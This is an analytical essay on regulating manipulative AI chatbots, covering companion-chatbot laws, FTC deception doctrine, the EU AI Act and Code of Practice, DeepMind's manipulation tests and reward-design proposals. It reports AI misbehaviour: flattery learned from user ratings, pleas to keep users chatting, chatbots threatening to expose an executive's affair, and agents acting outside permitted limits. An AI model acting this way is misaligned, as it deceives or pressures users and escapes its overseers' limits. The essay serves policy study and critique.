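The rule doesn't cover Paul, because he is an adult. Washington does require chatbots to tell adults like him that they aren't human at the start of a conversation and every three hours, while minors get the reminder every hour, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. The law firm adds that the law exempts general virtual assistants and some business and gaming bots. How courts read that exemption could matter a great deal, because six of the 16 people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had their relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

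California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot partly as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The operator must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. At least every three hours, it must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) points out that California, unlike those states, has no rule against manipulative engagement techniques. An earlier version of the bill covered unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back, but lawmakers removed that provision. A chatbot's plea to a lonely teenager to keep chatting therefore doesn't in itself breach SB 243, whether a designer wrote the plea or the model learned it in training.

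New York's law, in force since November 2025, protects users of all ages. At the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours during a long one, operators must tell users that they aren't communicating with a human. The opening notice isn't required more than once a day. The law defines companions partly by behaviour that a model could easily have learned, such as asking unprompted questions about emotions. But it doesn't require operators to stop companions from making people dependent.

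All three states do protect one group of temporarily vulnerable people, whatever their age, by requiring operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Mayer Brown explains that Washington's version requires a way to detect such expressions, referrals to crisis services, and reasonable measures against content that encourages self-harm. These duties apply to what the chatbot writes, whether or not anyone designed the reply. They would protect Paul if he wrote that he no longer wanted to live, but it is less clear that they were meant for a chatbot that threatens to kill itself.

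China goes further in requiring companies to look for signs that users are vulnerable. Its rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. This paragraph describes the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published in December 2025, and the final wording may differ. Under the draft, providers must be able to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and must intervene if they find extreme emotions or addiction. They must remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use. They must not design services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or cause dependence, and must not obstruct people who want to leave an emotional companion service.

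The prohibition on design goals covers only goals that a company has chosen. If a company trained a chatbot to get good ratings and the chatbot learned to encourage dependence, the company could say that dependence was never its goal. The rule against obstructing users who want to leave isn't limited to what a company intended, so an authority could apply it to pleas to stay that a chatbot learned in training, if the authority accepted that words alone can obstruct someone. The duty to intervene also applies to dependence from any cause, but to comply, a company has to analyse the feelings of everyone who uses its service.

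| Rule | Does it protect Paul from the plea? | Does it reach a learned plea? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5(1)(b) | Probably not, because loneliness isn't on the list | Yes, if it exploits a listed vulnerability and significant harm is likely |
| Washington, HB 2225 | No, he only gets notices | Probably, for minors |
| California, SB 243 | No | No |
| New York | No, he only gets notices | No |
| China, December 2025 draft | Perhaps, under the rule on leaving | Perhaps, under the same rule |

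JCOTS, a state commission in Virginia, has since studied two chatbot bills. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) recommends that lawmakers regulate design features rather than content. This would reduce conflicts with free speech, but the rules could fail to cover pleas that chatbots learn in training, because those pleas exist only as content. Lawmakers could cover them by treating the choice of reward signal as a design feature.

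### An inquiry and a fine

Two older cases are often cited in discussions of companion chatbots, but neither authority found that a company had manipulated anyone. In September 2025, the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information for a study. It asked the companies about their testing, how they make money from engagement, and how they develop and approve characters. The answers could help the FTC, at least, distinguish what the companies chose from what their models learned.

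Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million in 2025, two years after issuing an order against the company. The authority found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for processing personal data, had told users too little about that processing, and had no effective age checks even though it claimed to exclude minors. The same grounds would have applied to a companion that never flattered or pleaded. The case is still useful for people like Paul, because a company that needs a legal basis for using what he confides can't train on it as freely.

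### Age checks, reminders and the value of company

Rules for minors work only if a company knows which users are minors. Washington's duty applies when the operator knows a user's age or directs the chatbot to minors, so a company with a general audience may prefer not to ask users their age. If lawmakers close this gap by requiring age checks, adults may have to show an identity document or let a camera estimate their age before they can discuss a private matter such as a divorce. A leak could then link a user's real name to things they have told no one else.

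Age checks may be justified for sexual content despite this drawback, because the law has reason to treat children and adults differently there. They are harder to justify as a way to stop chatbots from pleading with users not to leave, since adults gain little from such pleas either, and a rule that protected everyone would not require checking ages.

Reminders that the chatbot isn't human are easier to implement but probably don't help much. If they appear at the beginning and then every three hours, someone who talks for two and a half hours every night only sees the first one. Most users also already know that the chatbot isn't human. One of the men Chen and Hiniker interviewed said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but that he still felt she existed. The participants in the farewell experiments had also been told that they were talking to an AI.

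Jon Pincus, who runs a privacy newsletter, made a similar point to Washington's lawmakers. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, he calls speaking in the first person these chatbots' most powerful manipulative technique and argues that a notice every three hours can't counteract it. He offers no measurements. A ban on the word "I" would also affect many harmless conversations. But he is right that the notice competes with hundreds of messages that suggest the opposite.

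A reminder to take a break at least suggests an action, but its design can discourage people from taking it. Joshi and colleagues reproduce a ChatGPT break reminder with a large black button labeled "keep chatting". The option to stop is a line of plain text that reads "This was helpful".

The strongest objection to strict rules is that some people benefit from companion chatbots. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which chatbots reduced loneliness, as well as a study that linked heavy use to greater loneliness. Paul may have nobody to call at midnight, and an hour of conversation with a chatbot may be better for him than lying awake. A law that required chatbots to drop all warmth, or to turn him away because software had judged him too sad, could leave him worse off.

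This objection is weaker against a rule about goodbyes. The people who stayed because of the chatbot's hint did not expect to enjoy it more, so a ban would take little from them. If companies made role-play and simulated emotion opt-in, as Joshi and colleagues recommend, adults could still choose a jealous or clinging character for a story.

Such a rule would be easiest to write for pleas and threats, which are simple to recognise but kept people in the conversation for less time in the experiments. Hints that the chatbot has one more thing to say are harder to prohibit, because a companion that remembered, just as Paul was leaving, that he wanted a reminder about his medication would use almost the same words.

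## Consumer protection law and undisclosed steering

Washington's new law gives Paul little protection because he is an adult. Section 5 of the FTC Act has no age limit and applies to most companies that sell to American consumers. The FTC has separate tests for deceptive and unfair practices, and neither requires it to prove that a company meant to mislead or hurt anyone.

### A flattering chatbot under two tests

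In a hypothetical case, Nina pays $20 a month for an assistant advertised as giving "honest feedback on your plans". She asks it about a café she wants to open with her savings of $15,000. The assistant calls the plan excellent and tells her she is clearly ready. She opens the café, and it closes within a year. The company had trained the model on customers' ratings, and customers gave high ratings to praise, so the model learned to flatter them, though nobody at the company wanted it to.

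Under a policy statement that the FTC issued in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The company says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, which means that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

Free Press (2026), an American media advocacy group, notes in its comment to the FTC that the agency needn't show that the practice actually deceived any particular person. "Honest feedback" is an express claim, and the FTC normally presumes that such claims are material. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office until 2021, calls it well settled that motive is irrelevant to liability for deception. A mismatch between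 what a company tells customers and what its product does can therefore be deceptive even if the product learned the behavior in training and the company never planned it.

The FTC would still have to show that the feedback wasn't honest, and nobody can prove an opinion about a café false. But it could test the assistant on the same plan while changing who the user says wrote it. Suppose the assistant calls the plan promising in 80 of 100 trials when the user presents it as her own, but in only 45 of 100 when she says a stranger wrote it. The extra praise would then depend on who she says wrote the plan. The FTC could use that as good evidence against a promise of honest feedback without having to judge the café plan itself.

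Without the promise, the case is weaker. Sayyed would class a slogan such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, meaning vague or exaggerated praise that ordinary buyers don't take literally. The FTC could argue instead that the company failed to disclose a behavior it had found in its own tests. The agency might then need a survey or similar evidence of what customers expected.

A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This unfairness test applies even if the company made no promises.

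Nina's lost savings are a substantial injury, but she might have opened the café even without the praise. Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, distress alone ordinarily doesn't count as substantial injury, so the test suits lost money and damaged health better than loneliness or dependence. The test is broader than the EU's ban on manipulative AI in one respect, because small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. In Marta's case, the FTC could add up the losses of all 750 subscribers who didn't cancel because of the plea.

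Nina might have avoided the loss by asking another chatbot. In *Comments of TechFreedom* (2026), Szóka, Jung and Boulton of the technology policy think tank argue that users worried about bias can put the same question to competing services. Asking a second chatbot is less useful against flattery, because it may flatter her too. Sayyed accepts that competition may make an injury avoidable, but not if the practice is undisclosed and hard to detect.

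The benefits the FTC weighs depend on which practice it examines. Undeserved praise does little for users beyond pleasing them briefly, whereas training on customers' ratings can also make a model clearer and more useful. The company would therefore want to defend its training as a whole. The FTC would do better to examine the decision to release the model without checking it for flattery, since such a check costs little compared with training a model.

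### The proposal of July 2026

The FTC's proposed policy statement deals only with deception and takes no position on unfairness. It stems from a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the agency to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC announced on 1 July 2026 that its commissioners had voted 2–0 to publish the draft for comment (FTC, 2026). At the end of August, the FTC still listed it in the official record as a proposal, and no final version had been found.

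The FTC contends that AI companies, by marketing their products as problem-solving tools, claim openly or by implication that the systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. Consumers rely on this claim, so a company that deliberately steers answers towards another objective without clearly saying so is likely to deceive them.

To show reliance, the FTC cites a claim that consumers accept answers without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. Szóka and colleagues trace the figure to a *Forbes* article about research by the AI company Anthropic, which found that 8.7% of users checked facts and claims that mattered. People who don't check may trust the chatbot, but they may also be busy or not care much about the answer. The figure is therefore poor evidence of what they believe about a model's training objectives, which the FTC needs to show.

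The FTC's examples are mostly political. According to the law firm Steptoe, they include a developer that secretly trains a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" in the facts, and a company that changes its outputs because of public pressure or its own policy preferences. The FTC also argues that a company might distort answers to avoid liability for discrimination under Colorado's AI law. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that Colorado has already replaced its original law with a version that takes effect in January 2027. In a footnote, the FTC says the new version raises many of the same concerns.

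In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC, a privacy research and advocacy group, rejects the FTC's claim that federal law overrides such state laws. It argues that a company doesn't deceive anyone by obeying state law, and that the FTC can't displace these laws through a policy statement. Sayyed sees no real conflict because, by the FTC's own reasoning, a company could follow Colorado's law and tell its customers how doing so affects the answers.

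### Sales and engagement as hidden objectives

Although the examples are political, the reasoning could also cover commercial goals. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, describes the target as undisclosed "ideological or other objectives". In the draft, the FTC treats a company's motive as irrelevant, whether it is profit, influence over public opinion or anything else. People don't expect a lender's sales target to shape the answer when they ask whether a loan is sensible, or that a company trained its companion chatbot to prolong conversations when they ask it about insomnia.

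A company could reply that users expect a commercial product to be engaging. The FTC concedes, in a passage quoted by IAPP, that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with clarity, brevity and other aims. That expectation justifies a friendly tone, but it is a less convincing defence of praise that encourages someone to spend her savings.

Intent matters more in the draft than in ordinary deception law, because the FTC targets deliberate design choices and excludes hallucinations caused by technical limits. A hidden instruction to promote payday lenders would clearly be deliberate. Training an AI companion to lengthen sessions would probably qualify too, because the company chose that goal. Nina's company treated ratings as a sign of good answers and never aimed for flattery, so the draft probably doesn't apply to it at first.

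That could change once its staff discovered the flattery. If they kept it because customers stayed longer, the company would arguably have begun "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective". *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, quotes this phrase as the draft's working test. Even before staff discovered the flattery, the FTC could bring an ordinary case over the promise of honest feedback, since a policy statement can't narrow Section 5.

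ZwillGen doubts that deliberate steering can be separated from technical limits. Developers decide when a model should guess and when it should answer "I don't know", so the number of hallucinations partly depends on their choices. The firm also notes that models drift towards giving answers that users want to hear, and asks whether a developer who trains this out has overridden users' objectives or prevented inaccuracy. If users want the best answer, as the FTC assumes, the correction should be lawful. But ZwillGen is right that the FTC doesn't address the problem, and a cautious company might not make the correction.

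### Who decides what is accurate

Even the draft's sympathisers ask for changes. Sayyed agrees with the FTC that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if it pursues objectives they wouldn't expect, and that fine print can't correct a misleading impression. The think tank FDD, in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), likewise treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue, but finds the draft's focus on intentional manipulation and misrepresented capabilities incomplete. Both defend the old principle that an adviser who secretly works towards someone else's goal misleads the client, and think it should also apply when software gives the advice.

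Critics mainly object to the FTC deciding what is accurate. Szóka and colleagues argue that most chatbot answers are non-commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects from this kind of supervision. They note that in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to act on a complaint about Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because the agency would have had to evaluate the content of the news. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly accuses the FTC of making itself an arbiter of truth. ZwillGen asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the three most influential Americans of the 20th century and got three different lists, none of which was wrong.

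Civil rights and consumer groups also reject the assumption that reducing discrimination makes a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center makes this objection in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. ZwillGen gives the example of early facial recognition, which worked well on white men but less well on women and people with darker skin. Developers improved its accuracy by correcting the bias.

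These objections are strongest where the right answer is disputed, as in politics or history, and much weaker for hidden sales goals. Szóka and colleagues themselves accept that product advice may be deceptive if it reflects a hidden financial interest, and they compare it to undisclosed paid search results. Flattery is harder to classify. A plea to a customer who is about to cancel looks like commercial speech because it concerns a purchase, but praise for a poem or a café doesn't.

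Sayyed would limit the FTC's theory to verifiable claims, such as claims that a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. Officials would not have to judge opinions. But most flattery is opinion, so the FTC could act against flattery only when a company had promised something specific about it.

ZwillGen prefers the existing rule that companies must have evidence for what they claim. Under that rule, Nina's company would need test results before it advertised honest feedback, whether or not anyone intended the flattery. The rule suits learned manipulation better than the draft does because it depends on the product's behaviour and the company's evidence. But a company can avoid it by promising less.

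### European law on selling and interfaces

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also applies without proof of intent. It prohibits practices that are likely to distort an average consumer's decision about a transaction, and it treats hiding the commercial purpose of a practice as misleading if that purpose isn't apparent from the context. A chatbot that secretly favoured a partner bank's loans could therefore breach the directive even if each loan was suitable.

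Nina's case fits the Directive less well. Opening a café isn't a transaction with the company that sells the assistant, so an authority would have to show that the praise affected her decision to subscribe or keep paying.

Personalised messages cause a different problem, because the average-consumer test works best when everybody sees the same advertisement. If a chatbot has learned a line that 98 people in 100 would ignore, and uses it only on the other two, the line may have no effect on the average consumer. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that the test may not be helpful when an AI system tailors its messages to individuals.

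The Directive offers some ways around this. As under the AI Act, an authority can consider an average member of the group a company targets. If a message was highly personalised, European Commission guidance from 2021 says the authority can consider the one person who received it. To judge the effect on that person, the authority needs their conversation and, ideally, whatever the system had stored about them. The Directive also protects clearly identifiable groups who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on them. The rules on groups are hard to apply when a model has learned in training whom to target, because the company may not know which users those are.

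Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. It could apply to a cancel button hidden behind several screens, and perhaps to a chatbot's replies if the conversation counts as part of the interface. An online platform is a service that stores users' content and spreads it to the public, so a companion app that publishes characters written by its users may qualify, while a chatbot that talks to each customer in private probably doesn't. The article also doesn't apply to practices that the Directive or the General Data Protection Regulation already covers, so it adds less to existing law than its wording suggests.

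The European Commission plans a Digital Fairness Act to deal with some of these problems. It held a public consultation in 2025 on dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation, among other topics, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the fourth quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the Council would then have to approve the act, so for now neither Nina nor an authority can enforce it.

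### What a label can do

In its draft, the FTC emphasises disclosure as the remedy. A company may pursue an objective that users don't expect if it tells them clearly enough. The further the product departs from their expectations, the more prominent and lasting the notice must be. This approach assumes that people notice disclosures and can use them.

Tang and Shin, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, describe a test of such advertising in an article republished by Inside Retail. They asked 179 people to complete everyday tasks with one of three chatbots. The first was ordinary, the second worked undisclosed advertisements into its replies, and the third labelled its sponsored suggestions. Someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-tracking app. Participants didn't know the study was about advertising.

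Half of the participants who received advertisements said that they hadn't noticed any advertising language. This is worrying, but it doesn't show that labels fail, because the figure apparently combines people who received labelled and unlabelled advertisements. If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 120 people received advertisements and 60 didn't notice them. Those 60 could be half of each group, which would mean the label made no difference, or everyone who received unlabelled advertisements, which would mean the label worked perfectly. Judging the label requires separate figures for each group.

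Advertising made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse on many tasks, yet many participants preferred the replies with advertising and found them friendlier and more helpful. Some said they had "outsourced" their decisions to the chatbot. A company that trained on such ratings could unintentionally reward hidden advertising, much as ratings can reward flattery.

Labels also work better for advertisements than for flattery. An advertising system can identify and mark paid suggestions. Nina's company could only address flattery with a general warning that the assistant may agree with users too readily. That warning would appear beside deserved and undeserved praise alike, so she still couldn't tell whether her plan was good.

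American constitutional law limits what the warning may say. The government can require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC would exceed this limit if it made companies declare that their systems aren't designed to give the best answer. Sayyed thinks an accurate factual notice would avoid the problem. A notice such as "We train this assistant on customers' ratings" might qualify, but few customers would conclude from it that they should distrust the assistant's praise.

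Disclosure can also protect the company more than the user. Under the FTC's reasoning, a firm that disclosed clearly enough that it trained its AI companion to prolong conversations could keep doing so. The agency could still call the practice unfair, but the company would argue that the notice let users avoid the injury. That argument is weak when a user already depends on the companion and may be unable to resist it despite the notice.

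A more specific warning would have to appear only on flattering replies, so the company would need to detect flattery as the model produces it. If it could do that, it could also have the model rewrite the reply instead of adding a warning.

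## Testing models and restricting how they are trained

Consumer law mostly applies once a chatbot has reached customers. The EU AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to look for serious risks before release, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of them. Other proposals would restrict the data and reward signals that developers use in training.

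### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

The Code describes one way for companies to meet their duties under the Act. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but they must meet those duties either way. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an edition of a newsletter on EU digital rules, counted 29 signatories in February 2026, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the chapter's duties, according to their statement in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text. A small firm that builds a companion chatbot on another company's model normally won't be one of them.

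Every signatory to the chapter must examine four risks: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition covers manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The drafters were particularly concerned about conversations with several exchanges and about influence that people can't reasonably detect.

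The word "strategic" fits a government or campaign that orders a model to persuade people better than it fits learned flattery, which nobody may have planned. But the Code's list of risk sources includes a model's tendency to manipulate or deceive, as well as its ability. Signatories must also consider public mental health when they look for further systemic risks, so a developer would find it hard to justify ignoring that its model had made millions of lonely users dependent on it.

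For each risk, a signatory has to:

1. write scenarios of how the harm could happen;
2. gather outside information, for example from research on vulnerable groups or reviews of training data;
3. test what the model can do and tends to do, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour;
4. estimate how likely and how severe the harm is;
5. compare the results with risk levels set in advance, leave a safety margin, and release the model only if the risk is acceptable;
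6. monitor the model after release.

Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the company can't find qualified ones or shows that the model is about as safe as an earlier one. The company then sends the AI Office a report with the test results, its reasons for going ahead, the system prompt and a high-level description of the model's training method and data. The report must contain at least five random samples from each relevant test. Five samples can show what a test looks like but not how often a model manipulates people, so the AI Office may ask for more.

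If further training undermines a company's case that a model is safe, the company must repeat the assessment before releasing the new version. This requirement could apply to an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users, but only if the company realised in time that the model's behaviour had changed. Signatories must also report serious harm to someone's mental health within 15 days of learning that their model was involved.

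The main weakness is that each company sets its own risk levels. These levels must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached, but the Code doesn't specify how much manipulation is too much. *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), by EPD, a European network of democracy organisations, calls the wording abstract and asks for it to name concrete threats such as voter suppression.

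The Commission has since discussed manipulation scenarios with signatories, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. At a later meeting in July 2026, the AI Office discussed using information about models' real-world behaviour alongside pre-release tests (CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*). This information is especially useful for finding learned manipulation because some tactics may appear only with particular users.

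### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order corrections (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fines for breaking the AI Act's ban on manipulative practices are more than twice as high.

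The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to Mondaq, some requests concerned security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq doesn't mention any questions about manipulation.

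The Commission's strongest public warning was also about a risk other than manipulation. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had acted outside their permitted limits, spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission could use the same powers if a company failed in its duties on harmful manipulation, but cybersecurity has attracted more attention so far.

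Officials don't have to rely entirely on companies' own tests. The Commission is building secure environments for examining advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

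Ordinary users can do less under these rules than under the ban. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's public complaints tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models. Marta could complain about the companion chatbot that pleaded with her, but she couldn't use this tool to complain that the developer of the underlying model had never assessed manipulation. A firm that built its product on the model could complain through a separate channel. The developer's employees and contractors could report the problem anonymously, and they are more likely than Marta to know about it.

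### Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's decision

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. DeepMind said the addition applied its earlier research on manipulation, and called its approach exploratory. In November 2025 the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

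In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. The first version, from 2023, had listed persuasion beside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet the revised criteria, which require, among other things, that a risk be severe, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

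Some evidence supports OpenAI's position. Opinions shifted by a chatbot mostly drift back within months, and a campaign still has to get people to talk to the chatbot. But someone who loses their savings or stops taking medication may not recover, even if the influence fades. Limits on campaigning and investigations of misuse also address people who tell a model to manipulate others. For manipulation that a model learns in training, OpenAI relied mainly on the Model Spec. The Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o nine days later.

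OpenAI has signed the Code, so it has committed to assessing harmful manipulation and setting a risk level for it anyway. DeepMind's threshold is more explicit, but it concerns misuse and requires severe harm on a large scale, so a model could flatter many people into poor decisions without reaching it.

### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which explains the method behind its Gemini 3 Pro results. The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each study covered public policy, investment or health supplements in one of the three countries.

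Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with arguments that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five pairs of messages with Gemini, which had instructions to promote one side without revealing this aim. The researchers also told Gemini to use specific manipulative techniques for half of these participants, and for the other half not to invent information or deceive anyone.

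Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus (or its local equivalent) to a campaign group. In the investment studies, they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on their chosen funds. In the health studies, they could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

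The researchers compared the results with those of people who had only read the cards:

| Topic | Strengthened an existing belief | Changed sides | Agreed to sign or seek advice | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of Gemini did better than the cards | Both did better | Both did better | No clear difference |
| Investment | Both did better, most of all the version told to manipulate | Both did better | No clear difference | Both did better |
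| Health | The version not told to manipulate did worse | The version told to manipulate did better | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Gemini clearly changed beliefs and, in some cases, behaviour. It worked best on investments and worst on health, where participants found it repetitive and less helpful. The cards it was compared with were also unusually effective in the health studies, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US. A company therefore can't assume that test results for one topic and country will apply to another.

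The researchers used another language model to check Gemini's replies for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. They checked only replies about public policy, because they had validated the method only on that topic. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden aim.

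Manipulative replies were therefore more than three times as common in one group, but most outcomes did not clearly differ between the two. Some techniques may have backfired. Participants were less likely to move towards Gemini's side when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged other groups or made people distrust their environment. These are only correlations. Gemini may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it was.

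The measure of success doesn't separate manipulation from honest persuasion either. Someone who changed sides after a conversation may have done so because of a good argument. Part of Gemini's advantage over the cards may also come from people being able to ask it questions.

The 8.8% figure is the closest the study comes to measuring learned manipulation, but Gemini still had a hidden aim in that group. Researchers would get better evidence of habits from training by adding a group in which Gemini had no orders and just answered questions, as it does for ordinary users, and examining the techniques in its replies.

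### What a regulator could infer from a pass

If a new model changes no more minds than the cards do, a regulator could reasonably conclude that it wasn't unusually persuasive with those instructions, topics and people. If the researchers had tried hard to make it manipulate, the result would also be some evidence that it hadn't learned an unusually effective manipulative habit in training, since an accidental habit is unlikely to work better than the model's best deliberate attempt. However, a habit could still build up influence over weeks, which the test didn't cover.

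A company can also find a clear effect and still say that its model passed, because its threshold may require severe harm on a large scale. A regulator should therefore ask for the measured effects and the reasoning behind the threshold, as well as the pass or fail result.

A model can have a low average rate of manipulation and still target a few vulnerable users. Errors in checking make such targeting harder to detect. If a model manipulates ten of the 1,000 people in a test, and the checking program wrongly flags 2% of the harmless conversations, the ten real cases will be mixed in with about 20 false alarms.

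Regulators could ask companies to test for targeting with pairs of otherwise identical users, as Williams and colleagues did. Companies should test the finished product, with its system prompt and stored memories, and repeat the test after every major update. DeepMind's study did not include companionship or mental health. Researchers can't ethically expose people in crisis to manipulation, so some of these tests would have to rely on simulated users.

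### Keeping human weaknesses out of the training data

Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, wants to prevent models from learning about people's weaknesses in the first place. His November 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, proposes "datarails", or legal limits on what developers may put into training data. He would ban research in behavioural economics and neuroscience from that data, including work on loss aversion (people's tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains), anchoring, herd behaviour, and the effects of time pressure and rewards on decisions.

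Skladany's main argument is that developers can't foresee every harmful answer, whereas they can inspect a dataset before they use it. He suggests several ways to check compliance:

- Developers would document how they had removed the material.
- They would disclose a random sample of their data.
- Governments would try to make models reveal forbidden knowledge.
- Outside hackers would earn bounties for doing the same.

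A random sample of the training data would be a weak check. If one document in a million contained banned research, an inspector who read 10,000 random documents would have about a 1% chance of finding any of it. For a 95% chance, the inspector would have to read about three million. A program could search the whole dataset, but someone would have to define what it should look for. Advertisements that claim "only two left", for example, use people's fear of missing out without citing any research.

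Skladany accepts that retraining existing models would use a lot of resources, but expects filtering to cost less than checking everything users upload to social media. That is plausible for new models, but a developer with a finished model would probably have to repeat weeks or months of training to be sure the knowledge was gone.

The idea isn't entirely new to regulators, because the Code already lists filtering training data as a possible safety measure. But excluding research papers from training would leave most of the sources from which models can learn manipulation. Skladany begins with an experiment in which chatbots threatened to expose an executive's affair, but a model can learn that affairs are embarrassing without neuroscience papers. Novels, sales scripts and users' ratings could still teach a model to manipulate, and Skladany concedes that models might discover people's weaknesses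 on their own. He argues that this doesn't excuse developers from acting now.

The best objection is that a model needs to understand distress to help. Suppose a woman writes that she has taken out a third loan to repay the second and can't bring herself to open her post any more. A model that knows how shame and time pressure affect people may notice that she is in danger and suggest a debt adviser. A model without that knowledge may just calculate the interest, and it would also be worse at warning her about a lender's sales tricks.

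Skladany would make exceptions for some medical and public health research and for specialised educational tools. But the woman would probably ask an ordinary chatbot rather than a specialised one. A narrower ban, for example on guides to exploiting compulsive gamblers, would leave more useful knowledge in the training data. It would also be easier to check, though it would do less to prevent a model from learning manipulation from other texts.

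### Barring engagement and approval as rewards

A different rule would forbid certain reward signals instead of restricting the training text. Developers could not train chatbots to lengthen conversations or bring users back more often, and a stricter version would also forbid training them to earn users' approval. A chatbot that pleaded with a user not to leave would then no longer score higher just because the user stayed.

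Lawmakers could also limit how much approval counts. Suppose a company combines two scores:

reward = (1 − w) · quality + w · approval

- Quality is a score from an expert or an automatic check.
- Approval is the user's rating.
- w is the weight of approval, from 0 to 1.

In the earlier worked example, vulnerable users rated flattery 0.35 points higher than honesty. If the quality check rates honesty d points higher than flattery, flattery earns more reward whenever w, the weight on user approval, is above d/(d + 0.35). When a false statement about a loan fee is easy to detect, d might be 1, and flattery would earn more only if w were above 74%. For advice on leaving a job, d might be only 0.1, and the threshold would fall to 22%. A single legal limit on w could therefore be needlessly strict for facts and too loose for personal advice.

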